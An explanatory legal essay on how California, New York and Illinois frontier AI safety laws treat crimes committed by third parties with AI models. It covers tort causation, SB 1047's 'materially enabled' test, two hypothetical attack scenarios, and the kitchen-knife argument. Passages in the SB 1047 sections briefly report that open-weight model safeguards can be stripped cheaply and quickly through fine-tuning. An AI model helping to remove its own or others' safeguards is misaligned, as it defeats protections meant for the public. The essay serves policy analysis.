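# How frontier AI safety laws treat misuse by third parties

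## Negligence, intervening crime and what a safety statute can do

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. California's governor vetoed an early bill in 2024, but California and New York enacted laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. In general, the enacted laws require developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Many of those risks involve third-party misuse, in which someone the developer neither employs nor controls uses the model to do harm.

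Suppose a stranger does this and commits a serious crime. The stranger can be held responsible for the harm, if the police find them. Whether the developer is also liable depends mainly on tort law, the largely judge-made rules under which injured people sue for compensation. The developer can argue that the criminal, not the company, chose to commit the crime. Courts were dealing with that argument long before AI models existed, and the new statutes are hard to understand without knowing roughly how courts have answered it.

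Negligence, or liability for carelessness, is the branch of tort law that matters most here. It is the only one that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some states may also come to apply the special rules on defective products, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product.

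### What the injured person has to prove

A negligence claim requires a duty to take care, a breach of that duty, factual cause, proximate cause, and damage. A case about a stolen taxi illustrates how these elements relate. In December 2009 a driver in Norwalk, Connecticut, parked his cab at a housing complex in a high-crime area and went inside, leaving the doors unlocked and the key in the ignition. Two teenagers who had been drinking and smoking marijuana took the cab for a joyride. In the next city, one of them fell asleep at the wheel, hit the car in front, drove over the kerb to get away and struck a pedestrian, Brenda Snell. Her treatment had cost millions of dollars by the time of the trial. Snell sued the driver and the cab company, but not the teenagers. The state's supreme court decided the case in *Brenda Snell v. Norwalk Yellow Cab, Inc., et al* (2019).

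By then nobody disputed that the driver owed Snell a duty of care, that he had breached it or that she had suffered serious injuries. Factual cause, which means that the harm would not have happened without the conduct, was also undisputed. If the driver had pocketed the key, there would have been no theft and no accident. But every harm has an endless chain of factual causes, so the law also requires proximate cause, which limits how far along the chain someone is responsible. Connecticut's test is whether the careless conduct was a substantial factor in producing the injury. Applying it involves deciding whether the harm was of the same general kind that made the conduct careless in the first place.

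A substantial factor need not be the main one. The trial judge told the jury that carelessness is a substantial factor if it "contributes materially" to the injury, but not if some other cause makes it trivial by comparison. The AI statutes use phrases similar to "contributes materially", but for a different purpose.

### When somebody else's crime comes in between

A superseding cause is a later act, often a crime, that courts treat as ending an earlier careless party's responsibility for the harm. The cab company relied on this defence, and the jury's findings on it were hard to reconcile. The jurors found that the driver should have foreseen both a theft and an accident, and that his carelessness was a proximate cause of Snell's injuries. But they also found that the accident lay outside the scope of the risk he had created, which meant a verdict for the defendants.

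The supreme court ordered a new trial because the two findings contradict each other under Connecticut law. If the teenagers' conduct was a superseding cause, the driver's carelessness cannot have been a proximate cause. The court kept the superseding cause defence for reckless and criminal acts, including those not meant to injure anyone. It also kept the limit on that defence, under which the teenagers' conduct would not excuse the driver if his carelessness had created a risk of the type of harm Snell suffered.

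The court kept the defence because, without it, a defendant whose fault was small might have to pay all the damages. Connecticut juries can divide damages among several careless parties, but a statute forbids them to divide damages between a careless party and a reckless or intentional one. A suit over AI misuse could easily raise the same problem, with a wealthy company as the defendant and a criminal who has no assets or hasn't been caught.

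Most people side with the defendant at first. *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, a Tulane Law Review article, describes law students who begin the subject doubting that a merely careless party should ever pay for someone else's crime. The article finds the same doubt in two defences that recur in the cases: that the defendant had no duty to protect the victim, and that the crime was a superseding cause.

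Courts once treated an intervening crime as automatically superseding, meaning that it relieved the careless party of liability. Now the outcome depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the crime. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a model jury instruction, a defendant seeking to avoid liability must prove, among other things, that it neither knew nor had reason to foresee that somebody would probably exploit the situation to commit this kind of crime. The instruction's notes quote the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, which reasons that a crime does not excuse the careless party if the likelihood of that crime is one of the hazards that make the conduct careless. For example, a burglary does not excuse a security guard who left the door open for the burglar to use.

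Courts do not apply this rule uniformly. The same notes include a 1993 California decision under which a crime will ordinarily supersede earlier negligence. The New York Appellate Digest (2018) quotes a similar starting rule in New York, that an intervening crime will "generally sever" liability, though the outcome depends on whether the crime was a normal or foreseeable consequence of the situation the negligence created.

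In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) think many courts would regard a crime committed with an AI model as foreseeable, because experts in industry and academia warn of serious misuse and many developers acknowledge the possibility. They caution that foreseeability is flexible, and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because liability for it seems unfair.

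Judges can also stop a suit earlier by ruling that the defendant owed no duty. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers this way even where misuse was foreseeable, and Ramakrishnan cites rulings that car dealers need not check whether their customers hold valid licences. States may therefore treat AI developers differently. Two years after the joint article, Ramakrishnan still found it unclear how much liability developers face for enabling foreseeable misuse, but rejected the view of some in the industry that they face none.

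### Five things a safety statute can do

Legislatures can leave these rules alone or change them. Van der Merwe and colleagues distinguish safety requirements, penalties for breaking them, and damages after harm has happened. The AI laws need a slightly finer division, because much of the argument about them concerns definitions and defences.

- A statute can define a risk. New York's RAISE Act sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) recounts. A definition obliges nobody to do anything until another provision uses it.
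- It can impose a duty. Under RAISE a developer has to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and a large one has to publish a safety framework.
- It can set a penalty for the state to collect. In Illinois only the attorney general can enforce the new law, SB 315, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). New York's attorney general announced a special unit for this work in November 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).
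- It can create a private right of action, which lets an injured person, and not only the state, sue for breach of the statute. Ramakrishnan gives two examples: California's SB 243, for certain injuries from companion chatbots, and the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill of 2025 aimed at AI developers more generally.
- It can change the rules of an ordinary tort suit, in either direction. California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing in a civil suit that the AI acted autonomously. A liability shield favours the defendant instead, by barring or limiting suits against a developer that meets stated conditions.

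Strict liability would be a larger change to the tort rules. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) objected that an early version of the bill made developers liable only when they failed to take precautions listed in the statute. Weil wanted developers to pay for the harm their systems cause even if no one could prove a lapse. A court would then decide whether the system caused the harm, rather than whether the developer took the listed precautions.

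A legislature that wants to remove the superseding-cause defence from ordinary negligence suits must change tort law, either expressly or by necessary implication. AB 316 expressly removes a different defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which is not what a developer argues when it blames a human criminal.

The causal language in the definitions identifies the dangers that the developer's safety duties concern. RAISE, for example, refers to a risk that a model will "materially contribute" to mass harm. This could be misread as a rule about who pays once the harm occurs, but a court hearing an injured person's negligence claim would still have to consider duty, breach and causation.

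The Illinois law, SB 315, creates no private right of action, according to the summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* page, so nobody can sue for a breach of SB 315 as such. Legal Examiner, a site for general readers, warns that individuals lack "the right to sue over harm caused by AI under SB 315", which is accurate only because it is limited to suits under that law. An ordinary negligence suit does not depend on SB 315, because, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* points out, tort liability exists in the background unless a law explicitly says otherwise. The statute may even help the person suing, because van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful or conclusive evidence of negligence if the legislature designed the statute to protect against that sort of harm.

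During the 2024 debate over California's SB 1047, the startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. The bill then required developers to submit safety documents under penalty of perjury, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) pointed out that perjury means knowingly stating something false. Critics had presented a duty to be truthful in a filing as criminal liability for misuse by others. Legislators replaced the perjury clause with civil liability for lying to the government. Brookings also argued that tort law already required developers to take reasonable care, the bill's central standard, so the bill mostly spelled out what such care involves.

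### Two scenarios

Two hypothetical cases help show where the laws differ. In both, the developer is large enough for the strictest duties in New York's law, which apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer promised a particular safeguard in its published safety plan, then skipped that safeguard.

**Scenario A.** A user gets expert-level help from the model with making a chemical weapon. The user then carries out an attack with it that seriously injures 120 people.

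**Scenario B.** A criminal directs the model step by step in an attack on a utility that causes $2 billion in property damage.

Both harms exceed the New York thresholds of fifty people and $1 billion. The cases differ in what the human contributes. In scenario A the model supplies expertise the user lacked, and the user does the rest. In scenario B the model carries out much of the attack, but a person is in charge at every step. Some of the statutory definitions depend on how much human oversight there was.

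With no AI statute in force, the victims in scenario A would bring an ordinary negligence claim. The skipped safeguard would help them show breach, since the developer had thought it worth promising. Factual cause would be harder to prove, because they would need evidence that the safeguard would have stopped this user, and the developer could reply that the user would have found the same help elsewhere. The developer could also argue that the user's crime was a superseding cause, but it would struggle to persuade a jury that it could not foresee anyone trying to build a chemical weapon when its published safety plan included measures to keep its model from helping with one. It might do better by arguing that it owed strangers no duty to guard against criminals, which is a question for the judge.

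Scenario B raises the same issues, and also the question of which kinds of loss negligence law covers. Ramakrishnan explains that negligence law protects property but imposes a duty to avoid purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. The utility could claim for wrecked equipment, but a shop that lost a week's trade in the blackout would probably get nothing.

State penalties do not fill such gaps. The Illinois maximum of $1 million for a first violation is 0.05% of the damage in scenario B, and the money would go to the government. A successful tort suit could recover far more, but no more than the company and its insurers can pay.

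### The laws and bills by date

There are also federal proposals, alongside the state measures below, to stop states from penalising developers for third-party misuse. The dates for SB 1047 come from Brookings, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and the entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the start date of SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) dates the signing of SB 315 to 6 July, while Latham & Watkins gives 7 July.

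- **2024, California SB 1047:** proposed on 7 February; both houses had passed it by 29 August; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.
- **2025, California SB 53:** became law that year and took effect in January 2026.
- **2025, New York RAISE Act:** became law that year and takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- **2026, Illinois SB 3444:** a bill proposing a liability shield for developers.
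- **2026, Illinois SB 315:** Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July; it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with outside audits from 2028.

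## California's SB 1047: harm a model "caused or materially enabled"

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 never became law, but its central term, "critical harm", reappears in later bills in New York and Illinois. The bill applied to companies that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power. In June 2024, the operations threshold was roughly ten times the computing used to train any existing model, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

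SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a short list of disasters, including those a criminal caused with a model's help. It would not have made them responsible for every crime committed with their models. The state attorney general could have sued developers that failed to take reasonable care. Developers would have had a little room to blame the criminal under the definition of critical harm, and more under the section on penalties.

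### Four kinds of harm

The enrolled text is the final version that the California Legislature sent to the governor. Under its section 22602(g), a harm was critical only if a covered model, or a derivative of one, had "caused or materially enabled" it. A derivative is, roughly, a copy of the model, whether or not someone has modified it. The harm also had to be one of four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that somebody makes or uses;
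- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, with the model either carrying out the attack or "providing precise instructions" for it;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

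Third-party misuse falls mostly under weapons and cyberattacks. A model can help with a weapon just by answering questions. The cyberattack wording also covers a model that only gives advice, if its instructions are precise and a person acts on them. The final wording is narrower than the June draft, which covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure without specifying the model's role.

However, the more closely a criminal supervises the model, the less likely the harm is to fall in the category for models that act with limited oversight.

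Unlike New York's law, the bill put no number on "mass casualties".

### What it meant to "materially enable" a harm

The bill did not define "materially enabled", and its supporters explained the phrase in at least three ways. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, gives the example of a malicious actor who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. The original developer has not materially enabled the harm if the actor could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch and access to the original was no help. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", or factual cause, of the harm. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi interpreted the phrase as requiring a significant contribution that was "counterfactually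 important to the outcome".

These explanations can give different answers. Suppose a skilled chemist would have made the weapon without the model, but would have needed another year. The model clearly helped, and a jury might well call saving a year significant. The developer would reply that the attack would have happened anyway. A court would have had to choose between the explanations. Under all three, though, a developer could enable a harm that somebody else deliberately carried out, because "enabled" assumes that another person acts.

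Three exclusions narrowed the definition further. One excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model. Calvin explained that a model could still enable a critical harm even if every fact it used was public, because it could do expert work on that material, such as combining obscure virology papers into a method for making and releasing a bioweapon.

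Another exclusion applied when a covered model was combined with other software but "did not materially contribute" to that software's ability to do the damage or help with it. For instance, damage from a criminal's hacking program would not count if the program used a covered model only to translate its menus. SB 1047 uses the phrase "materially contribute" only here, to limit its definition, whereas later laws make it central to theirs.

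The remaining exclusion covered harm that the developer did not cause or materially enable through its own "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model. It is hard to think of a case where a model materially enabled a harm but its creation did not. The exclusion seems to matter mainly in Calvin's example, where a modified copy does the damage and the original model added nothing useful. The exclusion refers to creating and releasing a model, whether carefully or not, and the developer's duties addressed carelessness separately. thezvi instead took the change to mean that the developer's failure to take reasonable care must have caused or enabled the harm.

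### Reasonable care and the ban on release

Before training a covered model, the bill required a developer to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down, and write a "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to set out precautions that would amount to reasonable care against producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It also had to describe how the developer would test the model and how those tests would account for the possibility that someone would modify it later. The developer had to ensure that its staff followed the protocol as written, publish a redacted copy, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

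Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. The developer had to take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model.

After release, the developer had to report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. Safety incidents included unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm, so a developer might have had to report someone else's crime even if it had done nothing wrong.

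Section 22603(c) also prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It made no exception for developers that had met all their other duties, so a company could in principle follow a good protocol fully and still break the law by releasing a model that remained too dangerous. The *Section-By-Section Summary* explains "unreasonable risk" as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which gives developers little guidance.

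Section 22606(b) gave courts more to work with. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court had to consider:

- the quality of the protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so the strength of a protocol could not by itself prove or disprove carelessness. A developer that skipped a promised safeguard would have breached its duty to implement the protocol as written and also given the state evidence of a lack of care.

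### How the causal test changed

The March 2024 draft had a more explicit causal test. Under it, a model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to enable one of the listed harms "in a way that would be significantly more difficult" without a covered model. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer had to determine before training whether it could reasonably rule out such a capability. If not, it had to adopt safeguards, and it could not release the model while there was an unreasonable risk that "an individual" might use the capability to cause a critical harm.

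The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dropped the "significantly more difficult" test in June. It gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. Under the test, the bill might not have covered the robot's maker, because anyone could have done the same with a knife. Wiener and the sponsors said they had meant to exempt only information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee wrote a narrower exemption for publicly accessible information.

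The committee admitted that this exemption was imperfect because it would in effect give AI models some of the protection that federal law gives the internet under Section 230, and because it ignored the possibility that information online had come from another advanced AI. The enrolled text partly dealt with the second problem by requiring a public source other than a covered model.

In August, legislators restored the comparison in a vaguer form. They changed "enabled" to "materially enabled" and excluded harms that the developer's own acts had not caused or materially enabled. The problem of the robot did not return, because a robot that stabs people causes the harm itself, so the developer need not have enabled anyone. But a developer accused of helping a human criminal could again argue that its help had made little difference, and the bill no longer specified, as the earlier draft had,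 how much difference was enough.

### The amendments Anthropic wanted

Many of the August changes followed a letter of 23 July from Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models and is one of the companies the bill would have covered. Anthropic told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill in its current form. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", in which the state could seek large penalties from a developer for an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, and that the state might enforce the wrong ones.

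Anthropic proposed to let each company decide the content of its plan and to rely on liability after a catastrophe. Under this proposal, a company would share liability if its plan fell short of best practice "in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe", even if a downstream actor had partly caused it. Anthropic argued that laptop makers cannot realistically prevent misuse, but AI developers can train their models to refuse destructive requests.

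Legislators accepted many of these requests. They removed a proposed state agency called the Frontier Model Division, made the quality of a developer's safety plan relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care, and limited the main civil penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a more familiar standard in tort law. They rejected other requests, including one to delete the catch-all category of "other grave harms" and one to extend the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days.

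Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested. The company thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but was not certain. One benefit, in its view, was that the bill clarified tort law so that developers "may share responsibility for foreseeable downstream risks".

The enrolled text imposes a duty of care that extends to harm other people do with the model, and it lists evidence for judging that care. It does not expressly include the rule Anthropic proposed in July, that a developer shares liability when a downstream actor triggers the harm. The duty of care and list of evidence might have led courts to the same result, but the developer could still have argued about causation.

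### Models that other people modify

Much third-party misuse begins with someone altering a model, often by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), so the bill had to specify whether the original developer was still responsible for the result.

Early drafts of SB 1047 exempted derivative models from most requirements and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that a developer could therefore have trained a model, copied it to different hardware and treated the copy as exempt. The committee closed this loophole in June by making developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives.

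The committee also doubted whether developers could handle that responsibility. Under the June draft, the original developer was responsible for a fine-tuned copy until somebody had used 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune it, nearly a third of the computing power that made a new model subject to the bill. But a model's behaviour can change after far less fine-tuning. The committee cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. OpenAI said its models began to behave differently after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of the figure for GPT-4's training.

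In August legislators added a cost threshold of $10 million for fine-tuning. Anthropic had asked for the greater of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost. Under that proposal, the original developer of a $1 billion model would have been responsible for fine-tuning that cost up to $100 million.

Supporters said that under the final rule, someone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning and passed the threshold for computing operations would become the developer of a new covered model. They said anyone who spent less would have no obligations, and the original developer would remain responsible.

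The enrolled text does not express this rule clearly. The definition of a new covered model correctly requires fine-tuning that costs more than $10 million. But the definition of a derivative contains the same phrase, and covers copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $5,000 is neither a new covered model nor a derivative. The August amendments seem to have put the cost phrase into both definitions. A court could have avoided the gap by reading the phrase as a description of the threshold rather than of the money actually spent. It would have had good reason to, since cheap fine-tuning is an obvious way to remove a model's safeguards. But a developer with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake would have argued for the literal reading.

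The summaries also overstate how sharply the $10 million threshold divided responsibility between the original developer and a company that modified its model. The original developer's protocol had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to "create another covered model" in a way that might cause or materially enable a critical harm. So the developer could hardly ignore expensive modifications, even if the company that made them took on its own duties.

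### Why open-weight developers objected

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. These developers cannot recall the copies, and one of their main complaints about SB 1047 was its requirement that they be able to carry out a "full shutdown".

In the June committee analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers might be liable for uses they had no control over. It wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable. In *All Eyes on Sacramento*, Kohler (2024) reports a related objection from Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who argued that people would be reluctant to build on an open model if a shutdown could disable it.

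The final text largely resolved the complaint about shutdown. It required a developer to be able to stop training and to shut down the models and derivatives it controlled, so a company that had published its weights did not have to shut down copies on other people's computers. Brookings traces some of the confusion to the June wording, which limited the duty to derivatives the developer controlled but did not apply the same limit to "a covered model". The August amendments added that limit.

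The bill's rules on shutdown, cybersecurity and incident reports applied to derivatives only if the developer controlled them, but its duty to take reasonable care over safeguards and its ban on release when the risk was unreasonable covered derivatives in general. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) therefore described the bill too narrowly when it reported that the attorney general could hold companies liable for models "they directly control".

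SB 1047 posed a difficulty for open-weight developers. A company that offers its model only through its website can watch for misuse and close accounts, but a developer that has published its weights must rely almost entirely on precautions it took beforehand. Brookings noted that committed individuals could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. It accepted that a jury might find a developer careless for releasing a dangerous model without restrictions, but added that ordinary tort law might already require the same care.

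According to Kohler, Wiener defended the bill to open-source developers by pointing to the $10 million threshold and the narrower shutdown duty. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was less conciliatory, arguing that open models can do irreversible harm and that terms of service banning illegal activity are no remedy. On his view, the objection is accurate, but the burden is justified.

### When the state could collect a penalty

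Section 22606 put the attorney general in charge of enforcement. The largest penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. The bill covered a newly trained model only if that computing power cost more than $100 million, so the maximum for a first violation would have been more than $10 million.

To collect it, the state had to show one of two things about the violation:

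- that it "causes" death, bodily harm, harm to property, or theft or misappropriation of property;
- that it "constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety".

The harm did not have to be a critical harm. A single injury would have been enough if a violation of the bill had caused it. The condition uses "causes" alone, while most of the rest of the bill uses "cause or materially enable". The attorney general would also have had to show that the injury was caused by the particular thing the developer did wrong, rather than just by the model.

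After a crime by a third party, the developer could have argued that the harm would have happened even if it had complied, for instance because the missing safeguard would not have stopped this criminal. It could also have argued that the criminal's act was a superseding cause. A court would probably have interpreted "causes" under ordinary tort rules, and the section does not require it to disregard an intervening crime. The attorney general could have answered that "causes" must include enabling, because the bill's purpose was to prevent harm that models help people do. But the bill's use of "caused or materially enabled" elsewhere makes that argument harder.

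Those defences do not fit a penalty for an imminent threat. The state would not have needed to prove that anyone had been harmed, so the developer would have had no injury to blame on somebody else. If a developer released a model that would guide any user through making a nerve agent, the likelihood that criminals would use it would be part of what made the release a threat. The developer would have had to argue instead that it had complied with the bill, or that the danger was not "imminent", a word the bill left undefined. The second argument might have succeeded if there was no known plot and no sign that anyone had tried to misuse the model.

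### Whether injunctions and damages also required harm

Commentators disagreed about what the attorney general could do before any harm occurred. Brookings wrote that, after the August amendments, the state could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. Anthropic told Newsom that the attorney general could still seek injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something), "including before any harm has occurred". thezvi read the bill the same way as Anthropic.

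Anthropic was right, because section 22606(a) first allows the attorney general to bring a civil action "for a violation of this chapter", without mentioning harm, and then lists what the state can recover. The paragraph on the largest penalties requires harm or an imminent threat, but the separate paragraphs on injunctions, declarations that a developer has broken the law, damages and legal costs do not. If legislators had wanted the condition to apply to every remedy, they could have put it in the opening words.

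Changes between drafts may explain some of the confusion. As the Senate Judiciary Committee described it, the spring version allowed injunctions and damages only in response to harm or an imminent risk, but apparently put no such condition on civil penalties. The final text reversed this. A reader who remembered the old limit on injunctions and heard about the new limit on penalties could easily conclude that the state always had to wait for harm or an imminent risk before seeking either.

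An injunction would still have been hard to get. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant one only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The harm need not have happened yet, and the section does not require proof that the threat is imminent.

The text attached no condition to damages either, but damages compensate for a loss, so the state would have needed actual harm, though not a critical harm, to recover ordinary damages. The *Section-By-Section Summary* describes damages as redress for harms that violations cause. The developer could therefore have raised the same arguments about causation as it could against a penalty for harm.

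The bill also left it unclear who would receive damages. Penalties would have gone to a state law-enforcement fund. The spring drafts had provided for damages to aggrieved persons, but the enrolled text refers only to "monetary damages" in an action by the attorney general. It gave injured people no right to sue under the bill themselves.

### Contracts that shift liability to users

A developer's terms of service might require users to give up any claim against it, or to reimburse it if it was sued over how they used the model. Section 22606(c) made such terms void so far as they concerned liability for violating the bill. It covered clauses that waived that liability, obstructed its enforcement, or shifted it to another person in exchange for access to the developer's products. The section specifically mentioned contracts of adhesion, which are take-it-or-leave-it agreements.

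The rule would have mattered most for business customers. A criminal who attacks a power station is unlikely to reimburse anybody, but a hospital group or software company that builds on the model has money, and a developer with enough bargaining power might have made that customer responsible for whatever the customer's users did. The bill would have kept the liability with the company that broke the rules. It would also have required courts to look past a corporate structure that a group of companies had set up to avoid liability unreasonably, if that structure would frustrate recovery.

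Under this rule, a developer could still forbid misuse in its terms and close the accounts of users who broke them. It could apparently still buy insurance, because an insurer takes on the risk in return for a premium, not for use of the model. The section also did not prevent a developer from arguing in court that a criminal had caused the harm, because it covered only agreements to shift liability.

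### The scenarios under SB 1047

Suppose SB 1047 had been in force, the model in both scenarios met the bill's cost threshold, and the developer skipped a safeguard it had promised in its protocol.

In scenario A, a user injures 120 people with a chemical weapon after getting expert-level help from the model. The first category of critical harm covers creating or using a chemical weapon if this results in "mass casualties". Nobody dies in the attack, but "casualties" ordinarily includes the injured, and 120 serious injuries would probably be enough. If not, the state could rely on the category for other harms of comparable severity.

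The developer would argue that the user could have found the information elsewhere. That argument should fail if the model supplied expertise that an ordinary person could not reasonably have obtained from public sources. The state would then also have a good case that the model materially enabled the attack.

The violation would be easier to prove than in a negligence suit, because the developer skipped the safeguard and so breached its duty to implement the protocol as written. The penalty would be harder to win, because the attorney general would have to show that the violation "causes" the injuries. To do that, the attorney general would need evidence that the safeguard would have stopped this user, and would have to rebut the argument that the user's crime was a superseding cause. The state could also argue that releasing the model without the safeguard posed an imminent threat to public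 safety. The attack would be strong evidence of the danger, but not conclusive proof that it was imminent at the time of release.

Victims could not have sued under SB 1047, but they could still have brought an ordinary negligence claim, because sections 22606(e) and 22608 would have left other law in place.

In scenario B, a criminal directs the model step by step in an attack on a utility, causing $2 billion in property damage. If this is a cyberattack and the utility matters to California's safety or economy, the damage is a critical harm, at four times the $500 million threshold. The criminal's constant supervision doesn't change this, because the cyberattack category has no test of human oversight.

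The analysis would change if the target were a chain of clothing warehouses. These are probably not critical infrastructure, so the state would have to rely on the category for models acting with limited human oversight. A person in charge at every step would normally rule that out, leaving only the catch-all category. The definition might therefore cover an attack on one target but not another, even if the same criminal directed the same model and caused the same amount of damage.

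The state could more easily show the model's part in scenario B than in scenario A, because the model carried out much of the attack itself. But a penalty for harm would still depend on what the violation caused, and the developer would still argue that the criminal was responsible. If the model had cost $100 million in computing power, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be about $10 million, or 0.5% of the damage. Any larger recovery would have to come through damages, which the bill did not cap.

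### The veto

The bill lost some support in the legislature. The Senate passed an early version 32 to 1 in May, the Assembly passed the final version 48 to 16 in August, and the Senate accepted it the next day 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Google, Meta, OpenAI and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill.

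Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill did not account for whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

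In the message, Newsom rejected some of the industry's other arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only law might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. He said any such law had to be based on evidence about what AI systems could do and keep pace with the technology.

In his veto message, Newsom did not discuss causation, the duty of care or the developer's responsibility for what users do. He came closest when he called for "severe consequences for bad actors", which could mean reckless companies, criminal users or both. He did not object to holding developers responsible for third-party misuse, and a later bill could have kept "materially enabled" while addressing every reason he gave for the veto.

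## The kitchen-knife argument and the replies to it

Opponents of SB 1047 often defended developers by comparing AI models with ordinary tools. If a man stabs his neighbour with a kitchen knife, the police arrest him, and nobody expects the knife's maker to pay. On this view, a company that trains a model shouldn't have to pay for its users' crimes either.

The kitchen-knife argument is better than it may look. A knife maker knows that a few of its millions of customers will hurt someone, but it can't tell which ones, and it can't make a blade that cuts meat but can't cut people. The attacker freely chooses to commit the crime, and criminal law already punishes that. If the maker were also liable, every cook would pay more for knives, and attackers would use something else. Much of this seems to apply to an AI model that explains chemistry or writes code, since students and criminals can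 use the same abilities.

The argument combines four claims: the maker was not careless, the criminal's choice breaks the causal chain, the maker cannot control how people use the product, and liability would destroy something useful. An AI developer may be able to rely on only some of these.

### Who makes the comparison

Most people who make the kitchen-knife argument are anonymous. johnswentworth's *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (LessWrong, 10 December 2023) quotes an unnamed commenter who thought it was not a manufacturer's job to make cars, ladders, knives or printing presses "robust to misuse", and who called liability for misuse "an absurd overreach". johnswentworth would once have agreed, but no longer does. *Thoughts on generative AI and responsibility*, a blog post of 8 January 2024, asks whether knife makers should be responsible for a murder committed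 with a knife. During the SB 1047 debate, readers of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge argued about whether AI was more like a knife, a Kalashnikov or nuclear technology. One reader who chose the knife still wanted to start regulating AI "while it is just a knife".

Better-known opponents of the bill compared AI models with tools other than knives. On 29 April 2024, Jeremy Howard of the AI company Answer.AI compared them with web browsers, calculators and word processors, whose developers cannot ensure that nobody ever uses them for harm (quoted in Willison 2024). Like AI models, these tools are general-purpose software, so the comparison is closer than the knife in that respect. Howard's full statement, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), called instead for accountability for harmful use.

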